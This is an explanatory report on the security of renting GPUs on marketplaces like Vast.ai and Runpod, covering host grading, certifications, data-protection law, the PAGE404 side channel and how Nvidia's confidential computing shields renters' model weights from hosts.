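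Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two more leaks in Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a data-center GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory and moves busy pages into GPU memory, by default after 256 accesses. All partitions share one pool of 256 counters and the driver that moves the pages. A spy can therefore access its own pages repeatedly, time each move, and infer from the delays what a renter in another partition is doing.

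The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with up to 94% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, far above the 5% expected from guessing. They could also estimate the number of tokens in a query and its answer with an average error of about five tokens, though they tested this on only 20 prompts to one small model.

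PAGE404 does not reveal the weights or the text of a prompt. The same channels can carry data out at about 8,500 bits per second, but only if a malicious program is already running in the victim's partition. At that rate, sending the 34 MB adapter from the earlier example would take about nine hours, and sending the 16 GB model would take almost six months. A malicious program with an internet connection could send either file much faster.

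The attack needs only ordinary user rights. It does not affect consumer cards. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own counters and separating the driver's work, but Nvidia told them it did not consider the finding a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, the connection between the chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. Nvidia's point about coarseness is reasonable for a renter mainly concerned about weights, but less so for a business that wants to hide which model it uses or when its customers are active.

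### Will an individual host install the fixes?

There seem to be no published figures on how quickly marketplace hosts install patches, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider that supplied three of the four GPUThor cards did not let customers turn ECC on. These were companies with staff, and hobbyist hosts are unlikely to be more careful.

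Protection also costs the host money. On cards with GDDR6 memory, ECC uses 6.25% of capacity, or 3 GB of an A6000's 48 GB, and slows some jobs by up to 10%. A host who turns it on ranks lower when renters sort by performance per dollar, and the renters it protects may not know the setting exists.

The IOMMU is often off by default, and turning it on may mean restarting the machine and changing a firmware setting. Some hosts may also leave it off because Vast.ai warns that VM settings can slow communication between cards. But a machine that offers VMs with GPUs probably has the IOMMU on, since passing a card through to a VM normally requires it.

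Updating the container toolkit takes little effort, but hosts have to do it quickly. Nvidia published its bulletin on July 15, 2025, and Wiz published a working demonstration two days later. A host who updates once a month could have been exposed to a copy of that attack for several weeks. Renters can usually check from inside the container whether ECC is on, but they normally can't see which version of the toolkit the host runs.

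Renting every GPU in a machine keeps other customers off it during the rental, which is worth the extra cost for some jobs. It doesn't protect against a previous customer who broke in before the host installed the patch, because the patch fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove whatever the intruder left behind.

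## How do marketplaces grade their hosts, and what does each grade guarantee?

Most marketplace grades measure a machine's speed and uptime. The higher grades also establish who owns it and whether it is in a professional data center. The host has root access at every grade, so even the best grade can only make theft less likely or easier to punish.

### Vast.ai's three grades

Every new machine on Vast.ai starts as "unverified". According to *Verification Stages*, part of Vast.ai's documentation for hosts, this only means that the platform guarantees nothing about the machine yet, and is not a judgment of its quality. Customers can still rent it.

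A host who wants the "verified" grade can begin with a self-test. According to *Minimal Requirements for Verification*, the test checks the graphics drivers, network speed, open ports, PCIe bandwidth, memory and processor, then runs a short trial job. The machine must also meet fixed minimums. For example, its main memory must be at least 95% of its total GPU memory, or 730 GB for eight 96 GB cards. It must run a server edition of its operating system, and it fails automatically if the owner also uses it for gaming or mining.

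Meeting the minimums only makes a machine eligible for verification. According to *Understanding Verification*, Vast.ai's software then weighs reliability, hardware, measured performance, and supply and demand. It typically favors uptime of at least 99.99%, or at most about four minutes offline a month, and strongly favors machines with eight RTX 5090s over those with one. Two equally honest hosts can therefore get different grades if renters currently want one host's cards more.

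The checks continue after verification. If the software detects a fault, it withdraws the grade until the host fixes it, and most error messages clear an hour or two after that. The listed causes include "detected abuse or policy violations", but the rest are technical faults that copying a renter's files would not cause, such as closed ports, failing disks and containers that won't start.

Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* describes verified hosts as "manually tested for reliability", but its host documentation says that verification involves no manual intervention. The host documentation is probably more current, because the compliance page still describes as pending a security audit that Vast.ai finished in 2025. Both describe verification as a test of reliability. Hosts pass the identity check when they sign up, so unverified hosts have passed it too.

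Verification helps protect renters from people other than the host. Vast.ai won't verify a machine that accepts SSH passwords, which intruders can guess. It restricts machines whose kernel has a vulnerability that attackers are known to exploit, and it favors machines that support VMs. These rules put some pressure on hosts who would otherwise neglect updates. However, the published rules mention the kernel and the graphics driver but not Nvidia's container toolkit, which contained the flaw behind the 2025 container escape.

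Above "verified" is Secure Cloud, a search filter that hides every offer except those from vetted data centers. The entry requirements in *Datacenter Status* concern the business more than the machine:

- a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security
- a registered company that owns the equipment, with identifiable owners
- government identification for the owner
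- a signed Datacenter Hosting Agreement
- at least five GPU servers
- a contract or invoice that connects the company to the data center

Vast.ai reviews these documents itself. Approved hosts get a blue label and usually rank higher in search results, which gives hosts a commercial reason to apply.

It is less clear whether every Secure Cloud host holds a certificate. In October 2025, Vast.ai wrote in *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* that all of them hold at least ISO 27001 and undergo regular internal and outside audits. But its application page, *Become a Certified Data Center*, tells hosts that certifications like this are encouraged but "not strictly required". Elsewhere, Vast.ai describes the requirement as ISO 27001 "and/or" a Tier 3 or 4 rating, which concerns a building's power and cooling. Vast.ai offers to supply certificates to customers' compliance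 teams, so a renter who depends on one should ask to see the certificate for the machine in question.

### Runpod's two clouds

Runpod has two grades. Community Cloud consists of machines from individual providers, while Secure Cloud runs in data centers. An old version of Runpod's *FAQ* called the community hosts "invite-only and vetted by us" but still recommended Secure Cloud for anything sensitive.

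According to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, every host must pass a "know your customer" (KYC) check, the kind of identity check banks use. Larger providers also sign a provider agreement and a service level agreement, which commits them to a standard of service. Runpod's host documentation, since deleted, described removing machines from the rental pool when their reliability over 30 days fell below 98%. That threshold allows more than 14 hours offline a month, far more than the uptime Vast.ai favors would allow.

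Runpod stopped accepting new community hosts in February 2026. Plushcap's *February 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, dates the announcement to February 24. Runpod explained that customers increasingly wanted infrastructure with formal certifications, and that Secure Cloud had grown enough to offer the range of GPUs, the redundancy and the uptime that production jobs need. It said that no incident had triggered the decision and that it had no complaint about existing hosts, who can continue. Runpod has set no date for shutting down Community Cloud.

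These commercial reasons are believable, since a hobbyist can rarely supply the paperwork that a corporate customer's auditors ask for. The closure keeps out anyone who would join now to look for data, but it doesn't change what existing hosts can read.

Runpod's *Ship AI products. Not infrastructure* places Secure Cloud in Tier 3 and Tier 4 data centers, which other companies run. Runpod says that third-party providers supply the data centers in all 31 of its regions, and that its own role is to assess, admit and monitor them.

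In *Vast.ai Alternatives*, a comparison for prospective customers, Runpod warns that Vast.ai hosts below the Secure Cloud grade can inspect a container's processes, files and attached storage. The same is true of Runpod's Community Cloud and of ordinary machines in data centers. Runpod says that it does not actively monitor customers' workloads on its own Secure Cloud, but nothing in the machine enforces that promise.

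### What the renter learns about the provider

Even the highest grade usually leaves the provider unnamed. Nanos and colleagues, who rate GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, placed both marketplaces in Bronze, the lowest category they still recommend. They compared each rental on Vast.ai to rolling dice. They thought the ISO 27001 certificates made Vast.ai better than the usual reseller of other companies' machines, but they wanted to know more about the provider than its country.

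Runpod's customers see a region and the word "secure" or "community", but not the provider's name. In *Runpod*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that several customers compared getting a good machine to spinning a roulette wheel. Those customers were complaining about performance, but the missing name also matters for confidentiality, because without it a renter can't look up the provider's owners, past breaches or lawsuits and has to rely entirely on the marketplace's vetting.

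### How other marketplaces compare

TensorDock's host contract doesn't grade hosts and relies on penalties. If a server goes offline for an hour or more, TensorDock charges the host five times the server's hourly earnings for every hour of the outage, so a one-day outage on a server earning $1 an hour costs the host $120. A host that loses a customer's data pays up to a month of the server's earnings.

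The ban on reading customers' data carries no such set penalties, though TensorDock may close the host's account and seize earlier earnings. The difference probably reflects what TensorDock can observe. Its monitoring detects a server that has been offline for two minutes, but the contract provides no way to detect a copied file. The contract also requires physical and network security against outsiders without naming a standard. It doesn't mention an identity check, although hosts are paid through a bank account or the payment company Stripe, which leaves a payment record.

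Other marketplaces differ mainly in when they check and what they try to detect. Aethir requires an identity check only for withdrawals, and Salad watches for hosts opening a job's files. On Akash Network, a blockchain-based marketplace, the customer may not know how many hosts are involved, because the terms allow several independent providers to process a customer's requests.

The table covers ordinary machines. Some marketplaces also rent out confidential machines, which do have a technical barrier.

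| Grade | Identity check | Reliability test | Certification | Contract with the host | Technical barrier against the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai unverified | At sign-up | Not yet passed | None | Hosting agreement | None |
| Vast.ai verified | At sign-up | Automated and continuous | None | Hosting agreement | None |
| Vast.ai Secure Cloud | Owner's identification and company records | Automated and continuous | ISO 27001, though Vast.ai's pages conflict | Data center agreement and data processing agreement | None |
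| Runpod Community Cloud | KYC | 98% over 30 days under older rules | None stated | Provider agreement for larger hosts | None |
| Runpod Secure Cloud | Runpod assesses each data center | 99.99% uptime promised to enterprise customers | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II | Data processing agreement | None |
| TensorDock | None in the host contract | Monitoring, with penalties for downtime | None in the host contract | Ban on accessing customer data | None |

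### What the certificates examine

ISO 27001 applies to an organization's system for managing information security. Auditors check whether the organization has written down its controls, follows them and can produce evidence. According to Runpod's description of its own audit, the controls include access to production systems, encryption, incident handling and supplier oversight. Auditors return every year and repeat the full certification every three years. Vast.ai's guide *Navigating Data Center Compliance* puts the number of controls at 114, which is the total for the 2013 edition of the standard. The 2022 edition has 93.

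SOC 2 is an auditing standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type I report, auditors assess whether the company's controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, they test whether the controls worked over a longer period, typically six to twelve months. Runpod says auditors may go through months of access logs, check that former employees lost access immediately, and review every security incident. The full report is normally available only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

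Tier ratings come from the Uptime Institute and concern the building. In a Tier III data center, staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting the computers down. A Tier IV building also keeps running when a part fails. These ratings are useful for a long training run but have almost no bearing on who can read the disk.

None of these audits checks whether an administrator is technically able to read a customer's memory. They do make misuse riskier for an employee. If a company logs administrator access and has someone else review the logs, a technician who copies a model may leave evidence, whereas a homelab owner controls all the logs. Vast.ai's data center partners also restrict entry, keep surveillance video for at least 90 days and require approval before anyone removes equipment, which should stop most people from walking out with a drive. These protections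 are much weaker if the company's owners want the data, since they decide who reviews what.

### Whose systems a certificate covers

A single rental can involve up to three organizations: the marketplace, the company that owns the servers, and the company that runs the building. A certificate for one doesn't cover the others.

Vast.ai announced its SOC 2 Type II report in August 2025, after a three-month audit, and has since moved to a 12-month cycle. *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2025) refers to Vast.ai's internal controls and platform infrastructure, which do not include a gaming PC in a host's home. Runpod is more explicit about the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate. According to Plushcap's *RunPod Blog*, Runpod announced the certificate on August 31, 2026, and added that it covers Runpod's own management system and "does not certify each individual facility".

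The data center's certificate may not cover the host either. Many companies that rent out GPUs keep their servers in racks leased from a data center operator. To qualify for Vast.ai's Secure Cloud, such a company submits the data center's certificate and an invoice showing that it is a customer there. *Navigating Data Center Compliance* likewise describes Vast.ai as confirming that the equipment is in a facility with a current certificate. The data center operator controls physical access to the servers, but the host has the root password, and it could apparently pass this check without an audit of its own.

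A renter can get a clearer idea of what a certificate covers by checking whose name is on it and what its scope statement includes. Under SOC 2, a company can leave its subcontractors' controls out of the audit, so it is worth checking whether the report includes them.

### What the higher grades cost

Few sources give prices for the same card across grades. The prices below are all for the PCIe version of the H100. The Vast.ai figures come from *Vast.ai Pricing 2026* (2026), a post on the blog of Spheron, a rival GPU marketplace, and hosts change their prices constantly. The Runpod figures are its own list prices.

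| Grade | Price per hour | 100-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai unverified | about $0.90 | $90 |
| Vast.ai data center | $1.50 to $2.27 | $150 to $227 |
| Runpod Community Cloud | from $1.99 | $199 |
| Runpod Secure Cloud | $2.89 | $289 |

Secure Cloud thus costs about 45% more than Community Cloud on this card. The gap is wider for the RTX 4090, which rents for $0.34 an hour on Community Cloud. Spheron's *Runpod vs Vast.ai GPU Cloud Pricing Comparison* (2026) lists the Secure Cloud price as $0.69, based on Runpod's rates on August 11, 2026. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs from $0.89/hr* gives a higher, probably newer, price. The premium is therefore between about 100% and 160%.

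Much of that money pays for uptime and support. For confidentiality, the renter gets a provider whom the marketplace has examined more closely and who has more to lose. Someone fine-tuning a model for 100 hours on Vast.ai would pay $60 to $137 extra, which is cheap if the model has any commercial value. But a year of continuous use on Runpod adds almost $7,900 for a single H100.

### When the law requires an agreement with the host

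In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes legal duties on renters who process other people's personal data. Under Article 28, the controller, normally the renter, may use a processor only if the processor offers sufficient guarantees of security and is bound by a contract. A processor that hires another company, called a sub-processor, needs the controller's written authorization, must impose the same data protection obligations on that company, and remains liable for its failures.

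Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, so a host whose disk and memory hold customer records is probably a sub-processor, even if it never looks at them.

Vast.ai promises in its *Data Processing Agreement* to have a written contract with every sub-processor that protects personal data at least as well as its agreement with the customer. This promise is credible for data center partners because they sign a separate data processing agreement, but for homelab hosts it depends on whether the ordinary hosting agreement is strict enough.

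The agreement also gives customers a list of new sub-processors on request. But when a customer has given general permission to use sub-processors, the GDPR requires the processor to announce changes so that the customer can object. A marketplace renter chooses the machine, but it is hard to object to a company that the offer doesn't name.

Customers have a right to audit, but it may not extend to the host's machine. Under Vast.ai's agreement, a processor or sub-processor normally satisfies an audit request by providing its latest SOC 2 report or an equivalent. A homelab host is unlikely to have either. Runpod's *Data Processing Agreement* allows on-site inspections at the customer's expense, but only after the customer shows that the documents Runpod supplied are insufficient.

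Runpod's agreement fits Community Cloud poorly. Its list of 15 sub-processors includes Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike, but no GPU host. Runpod may identify some sub-processors only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The security measures in the agreement rely on Amazon and on Secure Cloud data centers, and do not mention Community Cloud.

Runpod's general terms go further. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes them in *Community Cloud No-Warranty and No-Support Disclaimer* as stating that "Runpod is only the venue to connect Hosts with consumers". The same clause disclaims all responsibility for what hosts do. If Runpod is only a venue, the host may be working directly for the renter, who would then need a contract with someone they can't name. On either reading, it is hard to see how a renter could lawfully put European customers'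 records on such a machine.

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) works similarly for medical records. Hospitals, insurers and other organizations it covers need a business associate agreement (BAA) with any company that handles identifiable patient data for them, and that company needs one with its own subcontractors. Vast.ai offers BAAs only for its Secure Cloud, according to Runpod's comparison. No certificate replaces a BAA, and ISO 27001 certification is not the same as HIPAA compliance, according to Vast.ai's own guide. Neither law applies once the renter has removed identifying details thoroughly enough, which for many jobs is easier than finding a host who can sign the required agreement.

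Neither law protects weights as such. A renter whose adapter contains no personal data has to rely on contracts and on trade secret law, which in the United States and the European Union protects information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A thief would probably argue that an owner who uploaded the adapter to an anonymous host's computer had not taken such steps. Compensation from the marketplace may also be small. ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service* reports that Runpod caps its liability at six months of the customer's payments or $100, whichever is less.

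### Does vetting deter a curious host?

The strength of Vast.ai's argument from reputation depends on how much a host has to lose. If *p* is the chance that someone detects the theft and traces it to the host, *L* what the host would then lose, and *V* what the stolen model is worth to the host, copying is a bad bet when

*p* · *L* > *V*

Suppose a model is worth $5,000 to a host, and a host caught copying it loses one year of rental income. A homelab renting out one RTX 4090 at $0.34 an hour takes in at most about $3,000 a year, so it would profit from copying the model even if it were certain to be caught. A company renting out five servers of eight H100s each, at $1.50 an hour per card, can take in about $526,000 a year, so even a 1% chance of getting caught would make copying unprofitable.

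The real losses are smaller in some respects, because machines are sometimes idle, the marketplace takes a fee, and a banned host can list the same hardware elsewhere. A lawsuit could make them much larger, particularly for a registered company with known owners. The comparison still supports paying for Secure Cloud, because the threat of losing a year's income deters an established business at detection rates that are at least imaginable. For a model worth millions, that threat is not enough to deter either host.

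Verification gives much less protection against a dishonest host, who can earn the grade as an honest one does, by buying popular cards and keeping them running, and can collect rent in the meantime. A stable new machine typically reaches a 90% reliability score within a few days, though the 99.99% that Vast.ai favors takes longer to demonstrate. Someone looking for valuable models would want powerful, dependable machines anyway, since those attract serious customers, and the grade may even steer such customers toward a thief willing to wait for it.

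Identity checks deter theft better than the reliability test because they make it harder for a banned host to return under a new name. But they matter only once someone has traced a theft to a particular host. A renter can make tracing easier by using Vast.ai's data center ID numbers to rent from the same provider each time, which leaves a single suspect if a copy of the model appears for sale.

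## How does confidential computing on a data-center GPU shut the host out?

The grades in the previous section make theft riskier for a host but leave the renter's files readable. Confidential computing is meant to stop the host from reading them. The processor encrypts the renter's VM in memory, the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The host still supplies the machine, starts the VM and can shut it down at any time.

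The processor and the GPU both have to support confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), requires a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. For AMD, it recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects memory against tampering. The GPU has to come from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) or a later data-center generation. Gaming cards lack the feature.

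### The processor encrypts a virtual machine

When the host starts a confidential VM, the processor creates a new encryption key for it and keeps the key inside the chip. An encryption engine sits in the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory modules. The engine encrypts everything the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it.

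The hypervisor, the host's software for creating and running VMs, still decides how much memory and processor time the VM gets. But if it tries to read the VM's private memory, it gets an error or meaningless data, depending on the design, so the host can no longer copy the weights by pausing the VM and saving its memory to a file.

The host still loads the VM's firmware and startup software, so the processor computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The processor later signs this hash so that the renter can compare it with the expected one. The hash covers only what the host loaded at the start, so the startup software has to check the rest of the system before running it.

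Some data has to leave the private memory. The disk and network card belong to the host and cannot read private pages, so the VM marks a few pages as shared and passes data through those. Because anyone on the host's side can read shared pages, the VM encrypts files before they reach the disk and uses encrypted network connections.

### The GPU closes its memory

The host switches on the GPU's confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the card. The change takes effect at the next reset, which also wipes the card's memory. A dishonest host could leave the mode off, but the renter would see that in the attestation report.

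When the card starts, each of its small control processors checks the next one's firmware and runs it only if Nvidia has signed it. These checks are meant to stop a host from installing firmware that leaks data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the startup sequence from Nvidia's patents, its open-source drivers and a post by an Nvidia engineer on a developer forum.

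The GPU then sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region" that the rest of the machine can't access. On an ordinary card, the host's administrator can read and change the memory and the control registers (small storage cells that hold the card's settings) over the PCIe connection. In confidential mode, a firewall on the card blocks access to the protected memory and most of the registers.

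Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million positions in the card's 16 MB register space, as a host might. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, still returned something else. Some registers have to stay open so the host can manage the card, but Nvidia doesn't publish what most of them do.

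Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians administer the machine remotely even when its operating system isn't running. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode gives this controller only anonymous information about the card's health. The card also disables its hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

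Once a computing unit has used the protected region, the hardware also stops it from accessing anything outside that region. Only the card's copy engines, which move data in and out, can write to unprotected memory, and they encrypt the data first.

### The driver and the GPU agree on keys

The Nvidia driver runs inside the confidential VM, where the host can't tamper with it unnoticed. Before the GPU does any work, the driver and the GPU need a shared secret, but every message between them crosses hardware that the host controls. They therefore use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read.

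In its classic form, the card picks a secret number *a*, the driver picks a secret number *b*, and both know a public number *g*. The card sends *g*^*a* and the driver sends *g*^*b*, each calculated modulo a large prime. Both can then compute

(*g*^*b*)^*a* = (*g*^*a*)^*b* = *g*^*ab*

An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to calculate *g*^*ab*.

A host could intercept both key-exchange messages, substitute its own numbers, and set up one secret with the driver and another with the card. To prevent this, the GPU signs its exchange values together with its firmware's fingerprint, according to a description of the H100 by Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company. The driver checks the signature to confirm that the values came from a genuine Nvidia card.

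The driver and the card derive all their working keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100. Each of the eight copy engines has four, with separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and the kernel. The card's main control processor and its security processor have six each. The keys exist only for the session, and a reset destroys them.

### Data crosses through a bounce buffer

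The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the VM can no longer write directly to the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a bounce buffer, a region of shared main memory that the host can also read.

To send weights to the card, the driver encrypts a block in private memory and places the result in the bounce buffer. One of the card's copy engines fetches the block, checks it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. Results return by the same process in reverse. A host that taps the PCIe connection or reads the buffer gets only ciphertext. This blocks the attack described earlier, in which researchers rebuilt a neural network from recorded PCIe traffic.

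The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. For each message it takes a key *K*, a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (*IV*) and the plaintext *P*, and it produces a ciphertext *C* and an authentication tag *T*:

(*C*, *T*) = Encrypt(*K*, *IV*, *P*)

If the host changes a single bit of the ciphertext, the receiver calculates a tag that doesn't match the one it was sent and rejects the message.

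The initialization vector goes up by one with each message, so identical blocks of data look different each time they are encrypted. This also prevents the host from successfully replaying a recorded message, because the receiver keeps its own count and ignores any number the sender attaches. If the host resends message 57 when message 58 is due, the receiver uses the number for 58, so the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

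Existing programs usually need no changes, because Nvidia's software handles the encryption. The encryption limits how fast data can enter and leave the card, but it hardly slows calculations that stay in GPU memory.

### The renter checks both chips

The host could be faking everything described so far, so the renter needs attestation. The renter has to check two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

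The processor's report contains the fingerprint of the VM's startup software, the version of the processor's firmware and a short field that the VM can fill with arbitrary data. The processor signs the report with a key whose certificate chain leads back to Intel or AMD. The renter checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the intended software and makes sure that debugging is off, since a host may be able to read the memory of a VM in debug mode.

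The GPU's report rests on a secret key that Nvidia builds into each card during manufacture. The card uses it to vouch for a second key, which depends on the firmware that is running, and signs the report with that second key. Gu and colleagues describe how a program called a verifier then checks the result:

1. It collects five certificates that link the card's key to Nvidia's root certificate, the company's highest-level proof of identity. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate so that a compromised driver can't supply a fake one.
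2. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the signed report, which has room for 64 measurements of the card's firmware and settings.
4. It downloads Nvidia's list of correct values for that firmware and driver version, and compares them with the measurements one by one.

If a value differs, the card is not in the state that Nvidia expects. If everything matches, the user can set the card to "ready", and it will not run programs until then.

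The verifier can run inside the VM or on a remote server. If it runs in the VM, it is only as trustworthy as the VM itself, because a host who replaced the VM's software could also replace the verifier with one that approves every GPU. A renter therefore has to check the processor's report, which establishes that the right verifier is running, before relying on the verifier's result for the GPU.

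A GPU's report can have a valid signature even when the GPU is in an unsuitable mode. For example, Nvidia offers a developer mode that encrypts everything as usual but leaves the performance counters on. The report shows when this mode is active, and a renter with secrets to protect should reject any GPU running in it.

Both reports describe the machine at one moment. Nvidia's release notes recommend attesting regularly.

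### The key arrives and the model loads

The renter can now give the job the key to the encrypted weights without exposing it to the host. The renter's key server asks for attestation instead of a token that a thief could copy from the disk. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The key server sends the VM a random number, so that an old report won't pass as a new one.
2. The VM creates a fresh pair of keys in its private memory. It asks the processor for a report and puts a hash of the random number and the public key in the field it can fill.
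3. The VM also requests a GPU report that includes the random number.
4. The server checks both reports against the renter's rules.
5. If they pass, the server encrypts the weights' key with the VM's public key and sends it.
6. The VM decrypts the key and uses it to decrypt the weights in private memory. The driver then sends them to the GPU through the bounce buffer.

The host can copy every message in this exchange without learning the key, because the private half of the VM's key pair never leaves encrypted memory. The encrypted weights, a 16 GB file for the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, can sit on the host's disk because the host can't decrypt them.

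Nvidia published a design for this in March 2026. According to the summary *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), the design checks evidence from the processor and GPU together before releasing a model's key. It also runs each group of containers in its own confidential VM, so developers can keep using containers without relying on the host's kernel to separate them.

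OPAQUE, another confidential computing company, introduced a Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Its public demonstration used synthetic reports rather than reports from chips running a real job. Such a demonstration can show that a set of rules gives the right answer for a given report, but not that the system would keep weights from a host on a working machine.

When the job ends, the driver clears the GPU before the VM shuts down. A reset deletes the session keys and wipes the card's memory before the host can see it again. Any files left on the disk stay encrypted if the renter set up disk encryption.

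### Whom the renter still has to trust

The design treats the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators as possible attackers, along with the motherboard's startup firmware and all other devices in the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model also assumes the host can install different firmware on the GPU, move the card to another VM or pull it out of the machine.

The renter depends on a shorter list of parties, but a failure in any of them can expose everything:

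| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD: the processor, its firmware and its signing keys | The host reads the VM's memory, or a fake VM passes attestation |
| Nvidia: the GPU, its firmware and its signing keys | The host reads GPU memory, or a fake card passes attestation |
| Nvidia's driver and other software in the VM | Data reaches shared memory without encryption |
| The renter's operating system and program | An intruder logs in, or the program sends secrets out |
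| The key server and its rules | The server gives the key to the wrong machine |

The renter's own software is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. Attestation confirms that the VM started with the software the renter chose, but that software may have a bug. The host can read prompts if a program writes them to an unencrypted log, or if the VM accepts SSH logins with a password the host can guess. A standard image from the marketplace isn't safe unless the renter, or someone the renter trusts, has examined it.

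The processor's protection has needed repeated repairs. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX, all published between 2022 and 2026. Because the VM holds the weights before they reach the GPU and fully controls the card, breaking into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

Fixing many of these flaws requires an update to the processor's firmware, which the host has to install. On an ordinary machine, the renter can hardly tell whether the host has done so. With confidential computing, the signed report includes the firmware version, so a key server can refuse any machine with outdated firmware, and a host who neglects updates loses customers. But this works only after the flaw is public and the chip maker has released a fix.

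The design doesn't guarantee that the job will run. The host can cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to start the VM. It can still see where the VM sends data and how much. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should withstand "basic" physical attacks, such as tapping the PCIe connection, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. A host who owns the machine has plenty of time to try either kind, and researchers have since broken the protection with physical attacks.

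### What each generation encrypts

Nvidia introduced full confidential computing with the H100 in 2023. In the original mode, each confidential VM gets one whole GPU to itself, which rules out the attacks described earlier between customers sharing a GPU. The card also blocks other GPUs from reaching its protected memory over NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips.

One GPU often has too little memory to hold a model. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 140 GB, and an H100 usually has 80 GB. Nvidia later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs of a Hopper server to a single VM. It works only on air-cooled servers of Nvidia's HGX design with four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. The VM still encrypts what it sends to the GPUs, but the GPUs send data to each other over NVLink unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute this lack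 of encryption to Nvidia's concern for performance.

For a model split across eight GPUs, that traffic is mainly intermediate results, which can reveal something about the prompts. During training it also includes updates to the weights, and sometimes the weights themselves. A host would have to tap the links inside the server to read any of it, which is much harder than copying a file. The renter also has to pay for all eight GPUs.

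Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic and allows up to eight GPUs per VM. Nvidia has also added a single-GPU mode for the workstation-class RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, according to its release notes.

Blackwell hardware can also work without the bounce buffer. If the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, the VM can check the GPU's identity and then give it access to the VM's private memory, while the link itself encrypts the traffic. This is faster and leaves less room for software mistakes, since programmers no longer have to decide which data to encrypt. Nvidia's white paper describes this method as available in one place and as a future option in another. The second description seems closer to practice. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and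 Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for the new method in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

Rubin, the third generation, extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's product page *NVIDIA Confidential Computing* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, meaning every connection that carries data between components.

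Descriptions of these systems differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys used to "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it does. But in their step-by-step account for Hopper and Blackwell, the card decrypts data as it brings it into protected memory, and then processes it. Edgeless Systems likewise describes everything inside an H100 as plaintext.

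The weights therefore sit unencrypted in an H100's memory, and the firewall keeps the host out. Nvidia considers this safe because the H100's memory chips are inside the same sealed package as the processor. An attacker can't insert an interposer, a small circuit board that taps the connection, as they could with ordinary memory modules. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. The argument about packaging doesn't apply in the same way to the RTX PRO 6000, because its memory chips sit separately on the circuit board.

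| Configuration | Processor memory | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU over NVLink | GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, one GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted, with bounce buffer | Blocked | Closed to the host but not encrypted |
| H100 or H200, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted, with bounce buffer | Not encrypted | Closed to the host but not encrypted |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted, with bounce buffer or newer link encryption | Encrypted | Closed to the host but not encrypted |
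| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected"; Nvidia's product page does not specify encryption |

A listing for "a confidential H100" can therefore refer to either of two modes, so a renter who needs several cards should ask which one the machine uses.

### What outside researchers found in the H100

Most public information about this system comes from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University made the most detailed independent study of how its parts fit together. On a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, they assigned one GPU to a confidential VM. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record the data passing through them, and replaced an encryption library to see which keys Nvidia's closed-source software used and when.

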